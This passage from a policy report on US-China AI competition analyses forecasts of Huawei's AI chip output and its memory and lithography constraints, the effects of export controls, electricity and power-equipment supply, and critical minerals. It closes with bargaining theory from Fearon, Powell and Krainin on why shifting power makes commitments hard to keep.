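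*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also assumes high output from Huawei, with 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Under those assumptions, Huawei's total computing power still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because each new Nvidia chip does so much more work. The Council called its 2025 figure very aggressive and double the highest public estimate. Epoch and SemiAnalysis now put Huawei's actual 2025 output at about that number, which suggests that outsiders have at times underestimated the company.

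The lowest estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips, or 1–2% of the American total of 6.89 million. This percentage is relative to all American production, while Epoch's is relative only to Nvidia's, so it would be lower than Epoch's even if both agreed on Huawei's output.

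| Estimate for 2026 | Main assumption | Huawei's output | Share of rival's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled memory | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | No other memory | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia |
| Patel and colleagues | Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 chips | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues | Unlimited HBM | Over 5 million chips | About 17% of Nvidia, using Epoch's figures |
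| Council on Foreign Relations | Deliberately high output | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia |
| Feith, citing the Institute for Progress | All American output as the comparison | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of the United States |

These estimates depend most on memory, and the newest evidence on Chinese memory is mixed. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says CXMT will start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E output works, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like the previous generation. That may be good enough for Huawei's 950DT, which Epoch says needs HBM3-class memory or better, but the low yield makes each stack expensive.

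Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's packaging plant in Shanghai, which would stack the memory, is not due until the end of 2026. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production. Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high. Removing them all would reduce Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power only from 3.8% to about 3.3%, because most of Huawei's 2026 chips use other memory. A slow start would matter much more for 2028, because the forecast for that year depends on CXMT's expansion.

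CXMT has money to expand. It earned about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and could double its wafer capacity to more than 600,000 a month if it finishes all its planned factories. *Escape Velocity*, from the consulting firm Futurum, is more optimistic about CXMT's technology. It puts China one generation behind in HBM, with CXMT planning the next generation for 2027. The yields Reuters reported suggest that CXMT could ship a generation of memory and still be unable to make it cheaply in large numbers.

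### Chinese lithography machines

Better Chinese lithography machines would remove a limit that the forecasts to 2030 mostly treat as fixed. In June 2026 AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history to estimate how long China would need to develop such machines. It stressed that they are hard to copy, since an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. It forecast that China would produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

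A month later, news broke that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines in series, with the first due at the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong in 2026. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026. *Inclusive governance takes center stage* (The Standard, 2026) gives a figure of around 20 for 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

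Whether the AI Futures forecast has failed depends on what counts as commercial scale. Twenty machines in 2027 would fall well short of ASML's output, but would be far more than a reader would expect from a forecast of the mid-2030s. The reports include little about how well the machines work. The machines would let China make more chips of the kind SMIC already makes, but would not by themselves let SMIC make finer transistors.

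China is further from making EUV machines, which would let SMIC make finer transistors. A prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen generates EUV light, but as of September 2026 it had not made a working chip (TrendForce, 2026). Beijing's target for producing chips with it is 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic (Pao, 2025).

In October 2026 a start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed an EUV light source that it says produces 15 watts. ASML moved to sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* cites an estimate that the company needs another three to five years to bring its source to market, and a complete machine needs much more than a light source. Even if a Chinese EUV machine made its first chips in 2030, factories would need time to install enough machines to raise China's output of AI chips.

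### Do export controls slow Chinese chipmaking or speed it?

American controls limit what Huawei can make by restricting its access to HBM, lithography machines and TSMC's factories. But the restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China also help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, which leaves Chinese AI companies with little choice but to buy from Huawei.

Patel and colleagues argue that the first effect dominates. They estimate that Huawei could make about 300,000 chips in 2026 with only Chinese HBM and more than five million with unlimited HBM, all else equal. By Epoch's conversion, five million 910C chips would equal about four million H100s and cut Nvidia's lead from 26 to one to about six to one. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the HBM controls, because the higher estimate assumes that SMIC devotes all its most advanced capacity to Ascend chips. But in trade talks,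 Chinese negotiators specifically asked Washington to loosen those controls.

The opposing argument rests on Huawei's guaranteed market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip sales to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 as Nvidia lost its Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) attributes most of SMIC's recovery to the export controls. It also reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, in which firms planned to raise the share of their AI chip budgets spent on local chips from 30% to 46% within a year.

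More customers can also improve Huawei's products. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults. Epoch thinks Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei now that export controls push more of their work onto its chips.

The controls may also encourage Chinese toolmakers. ASML's finance chief has warned that the MATCH Act, a proposed American law, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML sells machines to Chinese factories and would lose business under tighter rules, but the argument is plausible. American Affairs, a policy journal, also says the need to replace American suppliers is helping to drive China's tool development.

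Much of the disagreement is about whether Huawei lacks customers or supplies, and in 2026 it lacks supplies. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, says it has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because demand in China already exceeds what it can make, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers have raised their prices by 20–50%. Huawei could make many more chips this year if it had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not if it only had more customers.

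Over a longer period, revenue from a guaranteed market can pay for new factories. So far there is little evidence of this at SMIC. Its second-quarter profit tripled, partly because of a one-time gain, but it invested $3.4 billion in the first half of 2026, barely more than the $3.3 billion of a year earlier. CXMT is expanding faster, but much of its profit comes from ordinary memory, whose prices have risen sharply this year.

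It is also unclear how much of China's drive for chip self-sufficiency the controls caused. Patel and colleagues note that the drive began before the controls, and argue that selling China more American chips would only meet its needs until its own production grew. Chinese industry observers quoted in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026) also say that the shift to domestic chips will continue whether Washington tightens or loosens its controls. If so, letting Nvidia sell to Huawei's customers would not slow Huawei much, and the main argument against the controls is weaker. But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in making the controls look futile.

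The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that U.S. export controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. That fits the evidence for this decade. The controls have reduced the number of chips Huawei can make and raised the cost of each, and they have probably also led China to work harder on making its own chipmaking tools. How much that extra work will matter in the 2030s depends mostly on lithography, where outside forecasts have been least reliable.

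### Ratio, absolute gap, years behind and sufficiency

Nvidia's lead over Huawei, measured as a ratio of their output, will probably widen in 2027 and then begin to narrow. Huawei will have used up its foreign stockpile while Nvidia moves to much stronger chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's to halve that year even on generous assumptions. After that, growing supplies of Chinese memory should help Huawei. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Nvidia would still produce 11 to 17 times as much as Huawei if it only doubled its output between 2028 and 2030. A ratio below ten to one before 2030 would probably require large supplies of foreign memory or a sharp slowdown at Nvidia.

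The absolute gap is growing quickly, and this is the most certain of the four verdicts. The gap is about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would be about 99 million in 2028, counting only Chinese HBM. Even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level and Huawei reached the top of Epoch's optimistic range, the gap would be more than 80 million in 2030.

The American lead is holding steady when measured in years. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, and Huawei's first chip to come close to it, the Ascend 970, is due in late 2028. Epoch expects a lag of three to four years through 2030. The lag can stay the same while the gap in power between the two companies' best chips grows from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, because Nvidia's newest chips are improving in larger steps. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", but Nvidia would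 gain from looser export controls. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* carries a rebuttal by Chris McGuire, a former American official.

The measure on which the American position is most likely to weaken is whether China can make enough chips for its own needs, though probably not before 2028. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028, and thinks computing chips may stay scarce after that. The investment bank Goldman Sachs is more optimistic about the longer term. It projects that Chinese production of wafers at 7 nanometres or better will grow by 46% a year between 2025 and 2035, and Chinese demand for them by 17% a year, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*.

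At those rates, supply would grow 44-fold in ten years and demand less than fivefold, so China could meet its needs by 2035 if it made at least 11% of the advanced wafers it needed in 2025. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects Chinese demand for computing power to grow exponentially and the shortage to get worse. If demand for wafers grew by 30% a year instead of 17%, China would have had to meet 31% of its needs in 2025 to meet all of them by 2035.

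## Whether China's electricity and manufacturing leads strengthen its AI

China has plenty of electricity for its few AI chips, while some American companies wait years for a power connection. China's gain from its electricity lead therefore depends on how many chips it can make or buy and how quickly the United States can add power. China's manufacturing lead also matters because American data centres need some of the equipment and minerals that China produces.

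### Electricity in the two countries

Engineers measure a power plant's capacity in gigawatts (GW) and its output over time in terawatt-hours (TWh). A one-gigawatt plant running continuously for a year produces 8.76 TWh.

China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). National Law Review's *The Grid's First-Half 2026 Fuel Mix* puts American demand at 2,079 TWh for the first six months of 2026, an annual rate of about 4,200 TWh, or two-fifths of China's 2025 use. The International Energy Agency forecasts in *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) that demand will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States.

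The gap in new power plants is larger. China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). American developers added 53 GW of large-scale capacity, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But solar and wind made up about 434 GW of China's total, according to official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear capacity.

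The United States is adding power capacity at a rising pace, while China's pace is falling. The EIA says developers plan to add a record 86 GW in 2026. WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that Chinese capacity in October was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 410 GW of additions in twelve months. Much of the slowdown is in solar. According to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), China installed about 124 GW of solar in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 315 GW in all of 2025. If American developers finish everything they plan, China's additions will have fallen from ten times those of the United States to about five times, but the absolute gap in capacity will still have grown by more than 300 GW in the year.

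Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in the United States than in China. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024, 45% of it in the United States and 25% in China. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's research arm, forecasts that data centres will account for 38% of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, but only 6% of the growth in China, where electric cars and heavy industry will account for much more.

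*Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, quotes a *Washington Post* calculation that Chinese data centres pay about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a third of the American price. But prices vary widely within each country. In *China could be the ‘big winner’ in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026), the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Baidu gives prices of 5 cents in some western provinces, 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai and 40 cents in parts of the United States. If both accounts are right, a data centre in Shanghai pays more for electricity than a typical American one.

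The same executive says that power can make up about 35% of the cost of running a model for its users. At that share, cutting the price of electricity by two-thirds would cut total costs by about 23%, but a chip that needed three times as much electricity for the same calculation would cancel the saving.

New data centres also wait longer for power in the United States than in China. David Fishman, an electricity consultant in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that connecting to the grid is "a non-issue in China". Some American utilities tell data centres that a connection will take years.

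### Two claims about spare Chinese power

News reports often say that China will have 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centres will need. Gordon repeats the figure in *Fortune* without qualification. The many articles that cite it rely on one forecast, from a research note by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that Bloomberg describes in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025).

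The comparison with data centres is accurate. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the IEA projects that data centres worldwide will use about 950 TWh in 2030, a constant load of about 108 GW. The 400 GW is harder to check. It is a national total, and spare capacity in the western deserts helps a data centre in Shanghai only if power lines connect them. China plans to raise its long-distance transmission capacity to 420 GW by 2030, according to Zheng. In *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, Rystad Energy expects Chinese data centres to reach 60 GW and use only 2.3% of the country's electricity by then. Even if Goldman's forecast were four times too high, the spare capacity would exceed that 60 GW.

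Another common claim, which comes from Fishman, is that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100%. A reserve margin is the capacity a grid has beyond its highest expected demand, as a percentage of that demand. Roytburg (2025) reports the claim in *AI experts return from China stunned* and adds that American regional grids typically have margins of about 15%.

China's margin depends heavily on how one counts solar and wind. Average demand in 2025 was about 1,180 GW. If peak demand was a quarter higher, at about 1,500 GW, China's year-end capacity of 3,890 GW would give a margin of about 160%. But solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening, and leaving out solar and wind cuts the margin to about 37%. Fishman's range lies between the two. Even 37% would be more than twice the American norm.

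A large capacity margin also doesn't guarantee supply, because capacity figures include coal plants without coal and dams without water. Bloomberg reports that China had power shortages in 2021 and 2022, when, by Fishman's account, it had at least 1.8 times the capacity it needed.

Official data for 2026 suggest that the slack is growing. Chinese power equipment ran for an average of 2,406 hours from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to WAM. That is a third of the hours available. Part of the fall comes from adding solar panels, which run for fewer hours than coal plants.

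### What a year of Huawei's chips would use

By a rough calculation, Chinese AI chips need little of this electricity. The calculation assumes that each of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 draws 2 kilowatts around the clock, a deliberately high estimate that includes the chip's share of the server and network. It multiplies the total by 1.5 to cover cooling and other overhead, because Rystad Energy reports that China set a target of keeping data centres' average total consumption below 1.5 times what their computers use. The chips would then need 4.5 GW.

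| | Huawei's 2026 output | Nvidia's 2026 output, if all of it ran in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Power per chip (assumed) | 2 kilowatts | 2 kilowatts |
| Multiplier for overhead | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Total power | 4.5 GW | 14 GW |
| Electricity in a year | 39 TWh | 124 TWh |
| Share of national consumption | 0.4% | 3% |

Huawei's chips would use about 0.4% of the electricity that China consumed in 2025. Chinese consumption grows by that much in about a month. This estimate assumes that each chip draws 2 kilowatts, but even at 5 kilowatts the share would be below 1%.

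The American column uses an overhead multiplier of 1.2, which the IEA gives as the upper end for the best large data centres. The column overstates how much power Nvidia's chips draw from the American grid, since Nvidia also sells to other countries, and it leaves out other companies' chips. But it shows why American companies worry more about power, since they have several times as many chips to run on a grid that supplies two-fifths as much electricity as China's.

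The Chinese government has also tried to stop companies building too many data centres. The IEA reports that senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment and that developers have cancelled many projects. China also set a target for data centres to use at least 60% of their capacity, according to Rystad Energy. This implies that many were using less.

The computing power a country can use is the number of chips it has multiplied by the share it can run. China can already run all of Huawei's chips, so doubling its electricity supply would add almost nothing to its AI computing power, while a million more chips would add their full output. If American companies had 5.9 million chips but power for only 80% of them, enough extra power would let them run about 1.2 million more.

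The value of a gigawatt for AI depends on whether a country has chips waiting for power, so negotiators can't set a fixed rate of exchange, such as ten gigawatts of Chinese power for a certain number of American chips. China's electricity also makes American chips more valuable to Chinese buyers, who could power them immediately. For now, China's lead in electricity probably adds to American leverage over chip exports.

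That could change as Huawei's output grows. In Epoch's most optimistic case, Huawei would make 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 20 times its 2026 output. At today's efficiency, the chips made that year would use about 800 TWh annually, which is 8% of what China consumed in 2025 and nearly a fifth of what the United States consumes. The IEA finds that leading chips have done 30–40% more work per unit of electricity each year. If the efficiency of Huawei's chips improved by 30% a year, they would use about 280 TWh. Huawei may improve more slowly, because its manufacturing partner SMIC is limited to older machines. In either case, China could use much more of its spare power than it can now.

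### Whether power already holds back American data centres

Several accounts say that China's leads in electricity and manufacturing strengthen its AI. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places around the world. Buyers wait two to three years for electrical transformers and about five years for gas turbines. Bloomberg reports that grid faults have disconnected data centres in northern Virginia, one of the industry's main hubs. Roytburg cites a Deloitte survey in which companies named stress on the grid as the main limit on building data centres. A Goldman Sachs analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) expects almost all American grids to lack critical spare capacity by the end of the decade.

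Some of the evidence that China's electricity lead strengthens its AI is weaker than it looks. Requests to connect large users to the Texas grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, nearly three times the state's record demand. But developers often apply for projects they never build, and the IEA warns against reading the queue as a forecast. Elon Musk, who builds data centres and would benefit from faster permits, said in January 2026 that outside China, companies might soon make more chips than they could turn on.

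Chips are also scarce. The IEA cites analysts who think the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. According to Zheng, Morgan Stanley predicts that American data centres will be 44 GW short of power by 2028. This widely quoted forecast looks high, because the shortfall would nearly equal the power needed by all the new AI servers that the memory supply could support worldwide in 2026 and 2027. Cooling and ordinary servers would account for part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

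The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI-focused data centres worldwide used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Power shortages have clearly delayed some American projects and influenced where companies build. There is less evidence that they have reduced the total number of American chips in use, and they may not do so while memory chips are scarce.

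American companies are working around the grid by generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. A data centre in Tennessee started with more than 400 megawatts of its own gas turbines and later switched part of its load to a 150-megawatt grid connection. Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026) reports that the research group Global Energy Monitor counted 189 gigawatts of gas plants planned for American data centres in August 2026, up from 97 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

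Most of these plants won't open this decade. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, though it made that forecast before the plans doubled. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the projects the IEA had tracked. On-site plants must also be larger than the load they serve, because there is no grid to cover a breakdown. The IEA estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre needs 130 to 170 megawatts of generators. Because gas turbines are scarce, the IEA doubts that on-site power is always faster than waiting for a grid connection.

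Some developers now order piston engines because manufacturers can deliver them much sooner than turbines. Global Energy Monitor found that engines make up nearly a quarter of the gas capacity planned for data centres. Engines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than the best gas plants. Technology companies have also signed agreements for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but the first will probably not start running until around 2030.

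The IEA expects the physical limits on American data centres to ease after 2030. Huawei's chip supply should grow fastest from 2028 to 2030, if Chinese memory makers meet their plans. China's electricity lead would therefore help its AI industry most around the end of the decade, when China could have many more chips to run and American builders might still be waiting for turbines. If Chinese memory production is late, American companies may have solved much of their power problem before China has enough chips to benefit from its electricity lead.

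### Power equipment

American builders may also need Chinese products to solve that problem. Chinese factories have about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, an industry official told Zheng, and Chinese transformer exports rose by more than 20% in 2025, to $8.7 billion. That total covers exports to all countries, so it doesn't show how much the United States depends on Chinese transformers.

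The IEA found that China has a large share of the supply for most of the components it examined for the newest AI data centres. A rack of AI servers now draws so much power that designers want to deliver it as direct current at 800 volts, which takes less copper and wastes less energy. They also want batteries beside the servers, because the load can swing by half within a second.

| Component or material | Use in a data centre | China's share |
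|---|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smoothing swings in load, backup power | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |
| Refined gallium | Chips that lower the voltage for the servers | 99% of supply |
| High-purity silicon | Raw material for power chips | 95% of the market |
| Ferrite cores | Compact electronic transformers | About 60% of the market |
| Silicon carbide power chips | Converting alternating to direct current | About 50% of supply |

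China's lead in some of these parts is still growing. The IEA reports that the leading American producer of silicon carbide went bankrupt in 2025 after fast-growing Chinese rivals pushed prices down. American demand for batteries is also rising. According to the EIA, developers plan to add 24 GW of large-scale storage in 2026, up from 15 GW in 2025. Developers would struggle to replace Chinese supply quickly, since nearly all the world's capacity to make the most common type of storage battery is in China.

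China's lead in transformers is more likely to shrink with time. Makers in other countries have full order books and good reason to build new factories, but they are short of trained workers and the special steel that transformers need, so expanding production will probably take years. Even now, a Chinese export ban would only slow new construction. Installed transformers last for decades, so data centres already in operation would be unaffected.

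### Rare earths and other critical minerals

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, including several that manufacturers use to make the strong magnets in electric motors, robots and hard drives. Many countries have deposits, but Chinese companies do most of the refining, which is difficult and polluting. China has a similar position in gallium, which is not a rare earth. Refiners extract gallium as a by-product of making aluminium, so another country could produce it by adding equipment at existing plants, without opening a mine.

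A mineral gives leverage if the buyer needs it soon, has small stocks and can't easily use something else. A complete ban on gallium would raise costs for American data centres and delay the 800-volt designs that depend on it. It would probably not stop construction, since the IEA expects companies to also keep building data centres with the older 400-volt alternating-current system. The broader economy would suffer more. Car makers and arms manufacturers use many rare-earth magnets, and their complaints could put pressure on Washington during AI talks even if data centres had no shortages.

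Replacing China as a supplier takes years. In 2010 China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands, and Japan responded by financing a mine in Australia. More than ten years later, Japan still bought over half its rare earths from China. A new supplier needs a mine, a refinery and a magnet factory, and each depends on the others for supplies or customers. It must also compete with China's low prices. A private investor who saw what happened to the American silicon carbide producer would hesitate to pay for a gallium plant.

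China can extend its lead in minerals by selling cheaply and reliably, and shorten it by restricting exports. The IEA notes that trade restrictions have already targeted minerals that advanced power electronics need. Low prices stop protecting China's lead once a government guarantees, for security reasons, to buy from a more expensive supplier. If the United States and its allies keep up such support, China's leverage from minerals will shrink over the next decade even if Beijing never uses it again, but if the support lapses when minerals are plentiful, the leverage could last much longer. American negotiators would have to treat it as nearly intact in an agreement signed in the next year or two.

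### Factories that use AI

China's manufacturing strength also gives AI companies more places to use their products. The IEA describes one race to build more powerful models and another to apply AI across the economy, and says China is particularly focused on the second. Cheap components help with this. Baidu's chief financial officer told Gordon that its driverless taxis in Wuhan can charge about 15 US cents a mile and still break even. He said Chinese makers can afford to fit both cameras and laser sensors, while some American companies have had to choose between them.

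It is less clear that factories make Chinese AI itself better. Many of the industrial robots China installs repeat a programmed movement and use no AI. Robots that use AI could give Chinese developers valuable data on physical work, and more data every year. But these robots would need chips, both in the machine and in the data centres that train their models, so the chip shortage limits this advantage too.

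Factories that use AI let the Chinese economy gain more from a model that is six months behind the best. China's disagreement point, meaning how well it would do without an agreement, should therefore improve as more factories adopt AI. The United States has no obvious way to reverse that through export policy, beyond restricting the chips. The factories give Beijing no direct leverage, though, because it can't withhold them from the United States as it can minerals or transformers.

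## Why shifting power makes promises hard to keep

If China's position improves over the next decade, Beijing may want better terms than the ones it accepts now. It could promise to keep the original terms, but no court could enforce the promise, and Washington would know this when it signed. This is a commitment problem, in which a side that expects to grow stronger cannot convince its rival that it will keep today's terms. The United States would have the same problem if its AI models pulled far ahead of China's.

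Political scientists developed the theory to explain wars. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to agree on one. Each may hide or exaggerate its strength, so the other misjudges what it would accept. But even when both know all the relevant facts, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain they both prefer to war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out when this lack of trust is enough to cause a war.

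### When a bargain breaks down

Powell's argument has four premises:

- Two sides are dividing something that yields benefits year after year, and neither can bind itself to a future division.
- Each can use force, or some other kind of power, to lock in a share of all the benefits to come.
- Using force destroys part of the benefits.
- The share that each side could lock in changes over time.

Under these conditions, the side that is weak now but growing stronger would like to concede enough to keep its rival from fighting. It can hand over everything available this year, but it can't credibly promise to hand over so much next year that it would then do better by fighting.

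Suppose two countries share a mine that will produce $100 million this year and $100 million next year, and then run out. Either can go to war for it. A war costs each side $10 million, and the winner takes everything the mine has left to produce. One country is in decline, and its chance of winning would fall from 70% this year to 50% next year.

If the declining country fights now, it can expect 70% of $200 million, less its costs, or $130 million. If it waits, the rising country could fight next year and expect 50% of $100 million, less its costs, or $40 million. The rising country will therefore insist on at least $40 million next year, which leaves up to $60 million for its rival. The declining country could get as much as $100 million this year and $60 million next year, for a total of $160 million, which is more than the $130 million it expects from fighting now. Even if the rising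 country drove the hardest possible bargain next year and left its rival only $40 million, the declining country's total would be $140 million, still more than it expects from fighting.

Now suppose that the declining country's chances of winning a war are 90% this year and 30% next year. Fighting now would bring it $170 million on average. Next year the rising country could expect $60 million from a war, so it would leave its rival at most $40 million. The declining country can count on no more than $140 million from settling, so it fights.

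| | Modest decline | Steep decline |
|---|---|---|
| Declining country's chance of winning this year | 70% | 90% |
| Its chance of winning next year | 50% | 30% |
| What it expects from fighting now | $130 million | $170 million |
| The most it can count on from settling | $160 million | $140 million |
| Result | Peace | War |

In the second case, both countries would do better than by fighting if the declining country took $175 million over the two years and the rising country took $25 million. The rising country expects only $10 million from war, because its chance of winning is 10%. But the declining country would need to receive $75 million of its share next year, when the rising country could get $60 million by fighting and would not settle for $25 million.

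The general condition for two years is short. Call the declining side's chance of winning p_H now and p_L later, and measure the two sides' costs of conflict, c_A and c_B, as fractions of one year's benefits. Fighting now brings the declining side 2p_H − c_A. The most it can get by settling is all of this year's benefits plus p_L + c_B next year. Bargaining must therefore break down if

p_H + (p_H − p_L) > 1 + c_A + c_B.

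The left side of the condition adds the declining side's present chance of winning to the amount that chance is about to fall. It comes to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 in the first case and 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 in the second, while the right side is 1.2 in both. A large decline is dangerous only when the declining side is also strong today. With these costs, a side whose chance of winning is 60% or less today would never have to fight under this condition, even if its chance fell to zero next year, because its rival could still offer it enough this year.

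Powell argues more generally that bargaining fails when the rising side's expected payoff from fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. In the second mine example, the rising country's expected payoff grows by $50 million, from $10 million to $60 million, while peace saves only $20 million.

None of this requires ill will or ignorance. In Fearon's account, both governments understand each other perfectly and agree on how strong each is. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. In his view, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much more of the world's oil, it could have driven harder bargains with an oil-dependent United States.

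Fearon also uses the theory to interpret the outbreak of war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". In his account, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear of Russian growth probably made them more willing to risk a war without being enough to cause one.

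### Slow shifts and payments in advance

Powell's examples involve large, rapid shifts in power, whereas the American chip lead is unlikely to collapse in a year. But Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts can also cause bargaining to break down if they go on long enough.

For example, two countries might share a fishing ground that yields the same catch every year, forever. A war over it would destroy a tenth of its value. The declining country's chance of winning is 90% now and falls by three percentage points a year, reaching 30% after twenty years. Both governments value each year's catch 2% less than the previous year's.

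A government looking only one year ahead would see no danger. The declining country expects to get 81% of the fishing ground's total value if it fights now, which is 90% of what the war leaves. The rising country could expect less than 12% by fighting next year. These shares add up to about 93%, so some division can satisfy both countries.

By the twentieth year, however, the rising country could expect 63% of everything still to come. Discounted at 2% a year, those later catches make up about two-thirds of the total value today, so a lasting peace would have to leave the rising country at least 42% of the total. The declining country can get 81% by fighting immediately, so the two claims add up to 123% and no division can satisfy both. The problem is worse when governments are patient. If both valued each later year 10% less than the one before, the claims would never add up to more than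 about 94%, and the two countries could keep the peace.

One reply to this argument is that a large enough payment in advance can make the bargain work. In the mine example with the steep decline, the declining country falls $30 million short of what it could get by fighting. The rising country would receive $60 million next year if peace held, but expects only $10 million from a war today, so paying its rival between $30 million and $50 million now would leave both better off than fighting. In the fishing ground example, an immediate payment of between 23% and 33% of the ground's value would work.

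The rising side has already offered all of this year's benefits, so the compensation has to come from outside the thing in dispute. It also has to come early, while the rising side is still relatively weak, and in a form that side can't take back. Gallium already in an American warehouse would meet this last test, but a Chinese promise to keep exporting gallium would not, since Beijing could stop the exports at any time. Rich countries can provide such compensation more easily than poor ones, so the theory gives less reason to expect a breakdown between Washington and Beijing than between two governments that have little to trade except the territory they are fighting over.

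The rising side can also give up some of its new strength, or agree to gain it more slowly. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of compensation this way. States that gained territory in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe sometimes allowed their rivals to gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack.

### Selling what makes the buyer stronger

In the mine example, power shifts by itself. In chip exports, part of the shift comes from the bargain, because a Chinese company that buys American chips can train stronger models with them. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled this problem as two countries dividing territory. Each year one country proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. Each country's share this year determines its chance of winning a war next year.

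Fearon found that the second country generally gives way a little at a time, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. As long as a small transfer changes the military odds only slightly, the first country can always make a demand so small that the second would rather accept it than go to war. Schelling called this salami tactics.

Fear of later demands makes a country concede less territory at a time. Suppose each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, a war would cost the second country as much as one year's income from all the territory, and both value next year 10% less than this year. The first country can then demand one more percentage point of the territory each year without provoking a war. If territory had no effect on military strength, the first country could take ten points at once. So a government may reasonably refuse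 a sale that looks profitable by itself, because it expects the buyer to bargain harder afterwards.

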